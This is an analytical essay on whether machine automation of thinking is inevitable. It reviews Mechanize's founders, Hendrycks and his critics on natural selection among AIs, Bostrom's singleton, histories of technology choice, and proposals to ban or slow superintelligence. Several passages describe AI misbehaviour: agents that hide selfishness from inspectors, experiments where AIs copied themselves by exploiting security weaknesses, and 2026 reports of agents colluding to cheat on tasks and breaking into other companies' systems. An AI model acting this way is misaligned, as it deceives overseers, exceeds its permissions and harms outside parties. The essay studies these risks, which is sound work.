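The founders explain why some technologies look like exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did nearly the same job for nearly the same price. They could do without human cloning because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. But the founders think AI can in principle do any task and has no substitute, and that a country that refuses it will soon fall far behind.

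Some inventions depend on earlier ones, but this limits their order less than the argument requires. If two unrelated lines of research each consist of three inventions that must come in sequence, there are still 20 possible orders for all six. The argument therefore has to rely mostly on incentives to explain why inventions would arrive in "roughly the same order" everywhere, and governments change incentives whenever they fund one field or tax another. The founders also concede that people can delay a technology. If a government delays one invention by thirty years while work on others continues, it has changed the order, which may matter a great deal if the others include defenses against the delayed invention.

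### From "more competitive" to "certain"

The founders' main illustration is a dirty room. One way to improve the cleaning is to give a worker a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up trash. Another is to build a humanoid robot that does the whole job. A worker with better tools still has to be in the room, but a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. The founders apply the same reasoning to almost every job and conclude that machines that fully replace workers will be far more competitive in the long run, "making their creation inevitable."

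A robot outcompetes a human cleaner only if it does the same work for less money, however many robots the factory can make. Say a cleaner with good tools costs $20 an hour and finishes two rooms in that time, which is $10 a room. A robot that finishes one room an hour is too expensive at $15 an hour and becomes the better choice once its hourly cost falls below $10. The founders can reply that mass production lowers costs and that the human will sooner or later be the most expensive part of the operation. That is reasonable to expect, especially for mental work, because copying a software agent costs almost nothing compared with building another robot.

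However, a cheaper method isn't certain to spread, because it can do so only where people are allowed to sell and use it. If the law requires a human doctor to approve every prescription, a machine-only clinic cannot open, however good its machines are. A country with many such laws would grow more slowly than its rivals. The founders think it would fall so far behind that it would have to drop those laws, but that depends on how large the gap becomes and on what the richer countries do with their advantage. Some populations might accept being poorer if it didn't also lead to their being conquered.

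Creating such machines would not complete the transition either. Machines can do most of the world's thinking only if nearly every firm, office and government department hands over its work, and people at each of them can attach conditions.

The founders argue that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming" advantages. If AI's advantages are large but slow to arrive, this rule does not show that refusal must fail. The founders also say that people can affect only the timing of automation, which matters to them because they expect automation to bring medical cures that would greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. They want to hasten it, and their essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers who would like to help.

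### Hendrycks on natural selection

The Mechanize founders expect competition to pick out the most capable machines. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will also pick out machines that look after themselves at our expense. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the fact that natural selection does not require genes or even living things. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it needs three conditions:

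- **Variation.** Individuals differ. AI agents will differ because an army, a bank and a student want different things from them.
- **Retention.** Later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, reuse their training data and imitate rivals, and Hendrycks notes that resemblance is enough, without exact copying.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others. Companies copy the agents that work well and drop the rest.

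AI development probably meets all three. Hendrycks then argues that an agent is more likely to spread if it is useful, merely seems useful, or is hard to switch off. An agent told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes earn more for its owner. Companies will check their agents' work carefully at first, then cut the checking to save money after months without a mistake. Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Many generations of AI could pass within minutes, while a human generation takes decades.

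*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticized Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without a formal model. It argued that any model should account for the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. It said the model should also include people's ability to give AIs incentive contracts, as employers do with staff, and to stop investing in the ones that shirk.

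Lewontin's conditions alone don't determine whether selfish agents will spread. Suppose some agents have strict constraints and others have loose ones, and that in each generation companies make 110 copies of every 100 loose agents but only replace the strict ones. If 1% of agents are loose at the start, they are the majority after 49 generations. Now suppose that inspectors find and delete a tenth of the loose agents before each round of copying. Of every 100 loose agents, the remaining 90 leave 99 copies, so the loose agents slowly die out. They spread only if inspectors catch fewer than one in eleven. All of Lewontin's conditions hold both with and without the inspections.

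The philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop this into a general objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They say Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in a broad sense that includes breeding when he argues that AI will evolve, but in a narrow sense that covers only blind selection in the wild when he argues that it will evolve to be selfish. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Domestic animals are usually defined as those whose reproduction people control, and so far people have also controlled the reproduction of AI. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

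Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that competition also constrains the breeders. A company that selects against selfishness may end up with a less profitable agent, while its rivals sell selfish ones. The human choice of which agents to build is then mostly a response to the market, so he sees little point in distinguishing it from natural selection. He adds that once people depend on certain agents, it may be too late to breed them differently.

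Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers demand it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced. These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they carry over to AI only in part. Everyone can see a plane crash and the airline pays for it, whereas an AI agent's misconduct may stay hidden or hurt people who never bought the agent. Regulators and courts also helped to decide which firms survived in both industries. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and its makers understand so little of how it works. They also caution that domesticated AI isn't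 necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI for killing just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

Deception is the hardest case. In the small model, loose agents spread if they hide well enough that inspectors catch fewer than one in eleven. Hendrycks observes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without removing it, because aggressive people learn to behave when others are watching. Boudry and Friederich find this circular, since an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They are right that deception cannot explain where the first selfish agents come from. But Hendrycks only has to assume that a few appear by accident, because selection would then multiply them.

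In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the dispute in the journal *PNAS*. They contrast a "breeder" scenario, in which people control how AIs reproduce, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody does. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Maarten Boudry welcomed the contrast but thought the paper exaggerated how close AI is to escaping its breeders. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves without permission. Both sides agree that freely reproducing AIs would be very dangerous, but they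 disagree about how near that is. The experiments support Müller and his colleagues on whether AIs are able to copy themselves, though an AI that does so in a test is still some way from a population that survives in the wild.

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He writes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that drives selection, and he is alarmed that some AI scientists, including Sutton, describe machines superseding humanity as a natural next step. Sutton expects an age of design to follow the age of replication, with AIs deliberately designing other AIs. Boudry and Friederich similarly doubt that a superintelligence would leave its own development to blind selection. But if several designers compete and the most aggressive design gains the most resources, the others will have to copy it even if they foresee the consequences.

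### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers competition among beings who can see where it is leading. He imagines people who have uploaded their minds to computers and begin to replace parts of their thinking, such as arithmetic or even decision-making, with specialized modules that do it better for a fee. Those who keep their whole minds gradually lose out. The result may be a rich and highly capable society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who prosper do nothing except repetitive work, so play, music and friendship disappear.

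Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate consciousness and everything that makes life worth living. He calls the beings who still have these things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans as such. He thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons.

Preventing ruthless competitors from arising would not be enough, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourced thinking and subsidizing whole minds. But a country that did this would become less productive than its rivals, and selection would start again among countries.

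How soon that matters depends on the gap in growth. Take two equally wealthy countries, one growing at 3% a year and the other, because of its taxes, at 2%. After a century the slower one still has about 27% of their combined wealth, and it takes nearly five centuries to fall below 1%. People could reasonably decide that the taxes were worth the slower growth. Uploads could multiply far faster. If one population doubles every week and the other every two weeks, the slower one falls below 1% of the total in fourteen weeks. Bostrom acknowledges that it might still survive as a small minority, but only if its powerful neighbors respect its property.

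Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. It has no competitors above or beside it, so it can favor what people value over what is most productive. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. Better surveillance, better lie detection, or a series of disasters might help to create one. Bostrom also sees a long historical trend toward political integration on ever larger scales, with a singleton as its logical end.

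The whole argument therefore depends on Sutton's first step, that nothing governs humanity as a whole. Sutton takes this as given, whereas Bostrom treats it as something that could change. If it can change, competition does not make the transition strictly inevitable, but escaping it may require great sacrifices. Whether a global authority would help also depends on what people want to prevent. A superintelligent singleton could not prevent the transition, which would have to be well under way before the singleton existed. It could only shape what came afterwards. To stop machines from ever taking over the world's thinking, humans would have to create the authority first and keep it in place indefinitely.

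Delaying the transition for a few decades, or keeping AIs from reproducing on their own, would require less. An agreement to do either would have to bind every power strong enough to overtake its members, but it would not need to govern anything else. It would not meet Bostrom's definition, because members could leave, so it might not last. Bostrom admits that an authority able to guarantee its own survival could turn oppressive, and that the oppression could be worldwide and permanent, with no rival left to bring it down.

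## The argument that companies and states choose the direction

Many historians and economists who study technology hold that a machine can usually take several workable forms, and that whoever pays for it picks the form that suits them. They disagree with the argument from competition, according to which companies and governments can only react to what their rivals do. If their view holds for machine intelligence, a few powerful backers may be steering the transition even if nobody could prevent it.

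### Winner on artifacts, Hughes on momentum

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case for this view in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which described some two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Some left only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Drawing on a biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner argued that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep poor and black people, who mostly travelled by bus, away from his public park at Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that New York already banned buses from its parkways and that buses could reach the beach by other roads, which would mean the bridges added little to the existing ban.

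Winner's second example is better supported. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines because he wanted to get rid of the skilled moulders who had organized a union at his reaper factory in Chicago. Unskilled workers ran the machines and made worse castings at a higher cost. When McCormick abandoned the machines three years later, the union was gone.

Backers can also shape a technology without conspiring. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner blames public agricultural researchers for having long worked on the problems of big farms. Research funding produced the harvester,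 but it spread through competition, because it saved five to seven dollars a ton and growers who kept picking by hand had to match that.

Winner thinks people could have designed or arranged the technology differently in all these cases. He contrasts them with technologies that require a particular kind of authority, such as the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command even in a democracy. If superintelligence is like the bomb, the decision to build it would largely determine who controls it. If it is more like the harvester, owners and legislators could still choose among several arrangements.

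Winner holds that people have the most freedom of choice when they first introduce a technology, because investments and habits later build up around it. The historian Thomas Hughes called this build-up technological momentum. He argued that society mostly shapes a young system, but that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows and acquires factories, debts, trained specialists and customers.

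Hughes's main example of momentum was the German chemical company BASF, which built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia during the First World War. After the war its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and began making methanol, then gasoline from coal. Cheap oil made the gasoline unprofitable, and in 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, got the new Nazi government to guarantee a price for it. Hughes did not think momentum was unstoppable. American carmakers turned to smaller cars in the 1970s under combined pressure from oil prices, foreign rivals and new laws.

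Because technology gains momentum, the best time to steer it is probably early, but that is also when people know least about its effects. David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that by the time people know a technology's effects, changing it has become expensive.

### Noble's machine tools

The historian David Noble gave the most detailed account of backers choosing between two designs. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts for other machines. In the 1940s, skilled machinists guided them by hand and judged the work by eye, ear and touch. Engineers who wanted to automate the job already knew roughly how to run the machine from a tape, because wartime work on aiming guns had produced similar controls. The hard part was getting the instructions onto the tape. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways to do this.

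General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed the first solution, record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape back produced identical copies. The system multiplied the machinist's skill but still relied on it. The second solution, numerical control, began with the engineering drawing. Programmers described the part's shape mathematically, worked out a path for the cutting tool, and coded that path as hundreds or thousands of instructions. This moved the planning of each cut from the shop floor to an office.

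Numerical control won largely because the US Air Force paid for it. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, persuaded the Air Force to back the idea in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a working machine three years later. Industry was not eager, and by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money. In 1955, when just one complete machine existed, the technology's promoters persuaded the Air Force to write numerical control into the specifications for the tools it was stockpiling. The Air Force then paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology.

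Because the Air Force was paying, builders competed on performance and had no reason to make a cheap version. The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt a single programming language, APT. It could describe the most complicated aircraft parts, but it needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers, which small shops couldn't afford. Noble estimates that the push for APT held back simpler languages for a decade.

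Noble thinks managers also preferred numerical control because they expected it to give them command of the shop floor. Machinists had long held down their output to protect their piece rates, avoid layoffs and keep some time for themselves. They could do this because only they knew how to run the machines. General Electric began its automation project in secret soon after the biggest strike in its history. Customers who saw a demonstration of record-playback showed little interest, and one asked for something that would "do what we say, not what we do." An engineer who had helped develop both systems told Noble that record-playback left the speed of the work with the machinist, while numerical control gave it to management, and he saw no reason why management shouldn't have it. In Connecticut, Noble asked two managers why their operators didn't write the simpler programs themselves. They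 gave technical reasons, and after Noble had answered each of these, one manager admitted that they didn't want the operators to do it.

The plan mostly failed on the shop floor. Operators still had to correct for worn tools, uneven castings and mistakes in the programs, so managers who had tried using unskilled workers soon upgraded the jobs. Many operators slowed the machines to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed speed, and some managers responded by programming them to run at 130 percent.

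Noble also compared two factories of similar size that made similar products on the same types of computerized machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers often locked the controls so that operators could not edit the programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, every operator learned programming and changed the programs freely. The Norwegian union was powerful. It had hired its own computer scientists and appointed a shop steward to examine each new system. Two factories are a small sample, and Noble says Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway. But the comparison suggests that the machines' effect on workers depended largely on who had power when the machines arrived.

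### How much of this was about control?

Noble's own account includes some evidence against his reading. He grants that the Air Force wanted parts too complex for record-playback or hand work. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and clamps that guide a cut, and the subsidies attracted manufacturers whatever they thought of their workers. Noble stresses control over workers because other histories leave it out. His interviews show that managers liked having this control, but they can't show that numerical control would have lost if managers hadn't cared about it.

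*David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial essay in *Technology and Culture*, reports that historians were divided over *Forces of Production*, the book in which Noble expanded the study. Most academic reviews were favorable, but the labor historian David Brody called the book's approach dogmatic, and Merritt Roe Smith, who admired the research, complained that Noble had disregarded economic explanations of innovation.

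B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company, also objected in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small workshops owned about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines and had bought them to make medium-sized batches cheaply. In his experience, the machines worked well only under an experienced machinist. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, disputed the figure. A 1983 survey found that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the machines, but they also had 60 percent of machine tools of every kind. By then, numerically controlled machines were therefore no more concentrated in large plants than other machine tools. Like Kuttner, Fallows thought Noble had overstated how far automation deskills workers.

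Both systems automated the work, so the Air Force and the managers were choosing between forms of automation. Noble's study is therefore good evidence that backers can influence what form a technology takes, but weak evidence that they can decide whether it comes. The losing idea also survived. In the late 1960s a Norwegian company used it in paint-spraying robots, which repeated a job after a worker had guided the arm through it once.

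The cases also suggest that backers can insist on a costly preference as long as something shelters them from competition. Moses had no rival building cheaper parkways, and the Air Force covered its contractors' costs. McCormick, who had to sell reapers, kept his inferior machines for only three years. But the Air Force was itself preparing to fight a rival power, which is partly why it wanted such complicated aircraft. It was much freer to choose how its contractors cut metal than to do without advanced aircraft.

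### Acemoglu and Johnson on automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly in *Power and Progress* (2023) that better technology does not automatically raise pay. Employers decide whether to hire based on how much an extra worker would add, and this can fall even while output per worker rises sharply. Suppose a hundred people make 1,000 chairs a day, and a new machine lets ten people make the same number. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but an eleventh worker might add nothing. A technology that gave people new kinds of work, or made each of them better at the old kind, would make extra workers more valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that societies can choose how much of each sort of technology they get, but that the choice usually falls to a small elite with the money and prestige to present its vision as the common good.

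Their history begins in medieval Europe, where water mills and windmills raised output, but lords and monasteries owned many of the mills and could force peasants to use them. Much of the gain went into cathedrals and the clergy's comforts. In the early Industrial Revolution, British textile machinery replaced skilled workers, hours grew longer and wages barely rose for decades. Conditions improved later in the nineteenth century, when railways and other new industries created many skilled jobs, and workers won unions and the vote. Their best example of shared gains is the decades after the Second World War, when American factories automated heavily but also created new tasks, and unions bargained for a share. Since about 1980, they say, companies have put most of their effort into automation, and the wages of less educated workers have stagnated or fallen.

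Taxes are one way governments influence this choice. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes came to at least 25 percent on labor but about 5 percent on equipment and software. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. At 25 and 5 percent, the worker costs the employer $125 and the machine $115.50, so the employer buys the machine even though it uses more resources. If both were taxed at the same rate, the employer would choose the worker without any ban on the machine.

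Other economists dispute the history. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found in 1983 that the real wages of British manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, while Charles Feinstein put the rise in working-class living standards from the 1780s to the 1850s at less than 15 percent. Robert Allen estimates that output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 and real wages by only 12 percent, but he attributes the gap to a shortage of capital. In his account, new machinery made investment so profitable that owners took a growing share of income, until the investment began to push wages up. If Allen is right, wages could have lagged for decades without any elite preferring machines that replace people.

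The two sorts of technology are also hard to tell apart in practice. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in 2023 that the same tool can automate one person's job and improve another's. London taxi drivers spend years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation software made that knowledge much less valuable, but it also let many ordinary drivers do similar work. An official told to subsidize only tools that help workers would struggle to classify such software.

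Acemoglu and Johnson want companies to build AI that helps people instead of imitating them. This makes economic sense as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone. The founders of Mechanize expect that advantage to disappear in nearly every job. If they are right, a society that kept people in those jobs would have to compete with more productive rivals.

### Talk of inevitability as a tool of power

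People who profit from a technology have an interest in convincing others that nobody can stop it. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, calls this doctrine "inevitabilism". Her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* is about companies that collect personal data to predict and influence what people do. She interviewed 52 specialists from 19 technology companies and asked why so many people say computers will inevitably be everywhere. Nearly all of them thought such talk was a cover for commercial aims. Zuboff argues that it makes a business plan look like a force of nature, so that objecting seems pointless. In her account, Google began to exploit its users' data for advertising because investors grew impatient when the internet boom collapsed, and the company could have done otherwise.

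In *Whose Singularity?* (2021), Andrew Davis similarly argues that Kurzweil's promise of immortality through the Singularity gives a sacred purpose to what is really an extension of corporate power beyond the reach of voters. He also compared the forecasters to a preacher who kept rescheduling the end of the world, and he considered general AI a distant and speculative possibility. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected. He may still be right about whose interests the prophecy serves, but that isn't evidence about how capable the machines will become.

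Two studies from 2026 examine what powerful people say about AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Rachel Leach classed eight of the 21 witnesses as part of the technology industry and five more as having past or partial ties to it. She then went through 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of about three lines and grouping them by theme. Both industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead in it to protect American values.

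Leach found that senators tended to drop caveats as they took up these beliefs. Sam Altman, for example, told them that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Leach also sees a contradiction in an industry that calls AI unstoppable but warns that strict rules would stall it. But both claims can be true if strict American rules would slow American companies while the work went on elsewhere.

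Leach concludes that belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering laws to slow AI or to limit the companies building it. This goes further than her evidence. She coded the passages herself and does not report how often each belief came up. The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers who had signed a public call for a six-month pause. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of the most powerful models. Congress didn't pass the proposal, but we can't tell from hearing transcripts whether the reason was talk of inevitability, lobbying, fear of China or simple disagreement.

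*The Compulsory Imaginary* is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Emilio Barkett chose them because they are the same kind of text and appeared within weeks of each other, but came from rival companies with different attitudes to risk. He finds four moves in both essays. Each writer distances himself from hype but then makes sweeping predictions, presents AI as the next step in a long human story, and admits to risks without changing his conclusion. Each also describes a future that seems to require companies like his own, while hardly mentioning that these are businesses. Rivals have reason to sound different, so Barkett infers that running a leading AI company pushes people toward this story, whatever their personality.

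Two essays are weak support for that inference, and Barkett allows that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the likeness. The parallel is also looser than he suggests. His evidence that Altman distances himself from hype is a brief admission that AI will bring serious challenges. The passage in which Amodei writes that humanity was already headed somewhere, "if not inevitably", is about democracy and the rule of law, not AI. Barkett adds that he hasn't studied how readers respond to such essays and isn't claiming Altman and Amodei are wrong.

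Even if talk of inevitability never swayed a legislator, it could push competitors into the race to be first that Fisher and Severini warn of. Suppose a company would win any race it entered, and values a world without AGI at 10, being first to build it at 6, and being beaten to it at 0. Racing is then worth 6, and holding back is worth 10 times the chance that everyone else holds back too, so the company should hold back only if it puts that chance above 60 percent. If confident predictions lower its estimate from 70 to 50 percent, it joins the race, and any rival that notices has a reason to lower its own estimate.

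Belief in AGI can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Bostrom took the dates for AGI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* from surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organized, which means many of them probably took AGI seriously already.

Fisher and Severini's argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how much of the race is due to belief in inevitability. A company that thought AGI merely possible might race just as hard for ordinary profits. The effect on governments is easier to check, because many of them have used the same language. *The Stories We Govern By* cites a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that the official AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. That view did not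 stop France and Germany from joining the other members of the European Union in 2024 in adopting a binding law on AI, which bans some uses.

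## The argument that the transition can be refused, slowed or redirected

If companies and governments choose what form a technology takes, the public might persuade them to choose differently or to hold back. People who want this ask for different things. Some want everyone to refuse to build superintelligence, which fails if one capable developer continues. Some want AI to advance more slowly, and would count a year's delay as a success even if work then resumed. Others want to redirect effort from machines that replace workers to machines that assist them, which doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI.

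### Refusing to build superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the starkest case for refusal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals directly. Nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to know what the AI will pursue in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence trained this way to want things unrelated to human welfare, and to kill people to stop them from building a rival or as a side effect of using the planet for its own ends. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call for a worldwide halt that binds careful developers as well as reckless ones.

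Researchers at the same institute have drafted a treaty for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs, possibly for decades. The ban would cover some runs smaller than those used to train existing models. The researchers concede that the world would give up useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

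Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, far below the book's near certainty, would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task.

The founders of Mechanize objected, in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that the theory in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unfalsifiable. A year after the book was published, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post with the same title as the book, pointed to events that bear on the theory. Over the summer of 2026, groups of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and broke into other companies' systems. This is strong evidence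 that present training methods can produce agents that work together against their makers' wishes. But people who think AI is dangerous but fixable would also have expected something like this, so the episode does little to settle whether AI development should be stopped or slowed.

The broadest call for refusal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser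 Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

The wording makes both conditions necessary but does not guarantee that meeting them would end the prohibition. It also does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents. The prohibition could be brief if researchers soon found a convincing method of control, and would be permanent if they never did. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Statement is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, but its signatories want to decide when and on what terms.

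The institute published a US poll alongside it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want rules for AI and still want their own country to develop superintelligence first.

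Legislators have since proposed going further. On 8 September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to the campaigner Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban that would be permanent, unlike the Statement's, and would carry prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass, though employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it. Both chambers sent the bill to committee, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported in November, and it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress.

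How much these proposals would prevent depends on how they define superintelligence. The Statement concerns machines that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. But billions of copies of a machine only as able as a person could do most of the world's thinking, so even a perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence in that sense might not stop the transition. The American bill would close much of that gap, because Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which covers AGI.

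### Slowing down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), co-founder of the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued that people who feared AI had neglected the obvious option of not building dangerous AI, at least while nobody knew how dangerous it was. When she wrote in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, few of them were trying to slow AI down. Most worked on making it safe or on helping a careful company build it first. Grace thought they had dismissed slowing down as impossible without examining it.

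Grace noticed a double standard about ambition, which Matuschak also highlights in notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*. People who set out to build something like a god, or to solve the mathematics of controlling one, would call it hopeless to persuade a few thousand researchers or pass a regulation. Grace also pointed out that slowing AI doesn't require a world government. Researchers can decline the riskiest projects, funders can move their money, laboratories can publish less and governments can demand tests, and each may gain some time on its own. She didn't accept that this made anyone a Luddite, since societies often decline particular technologies while welcoming others.

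In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) answers the argument from competition by observing that one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Suppose a country values building superintelligence first and surviving at 100, and extinction at 0. If it races, it will build superintelligence first, but with a 30 percent chance of extinction. If it holds back, a rival will build it more slowly, with a 20 percent chance of extinction. Racing is worth 70, and holding back is worth 80 percent of the value the country places on surviving a rival's success. The country should therefore hold back if it values that outcome above 87.5, but if it values it at 60, it should still race. Grace's argument against racing is thus strongest for rivals who could tolerate each other's victory.

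Critics of slowing reply that a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that stops training for four years can then use four times as much for the same money, and the public faces one large jump instead of a series of smaller ones. This is a serious objection to a short, complete halt after which everyone resumes at full speed, but a weaker one to a steady slowdown or a slowdown that also limits the supply of chips.

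Another reply is that extra time is of little use unless people know what to do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers on the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had shown what misbehaving models could do. He now believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. His earlier objection has some force against an early pause, but campaigns for treaties and laws take years, and people who started in 2022 were more likely to have something ready when extra time became useful.

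Sam Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable but objects to letting companies set the pace, especially when the one proposing it is winning. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and made its staff wait 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one. Six weeks is a real setback for a company in a race, but it is about a ninth of the shorter delay that Amodei says would help, and a delay at one company slows the whole field by less.

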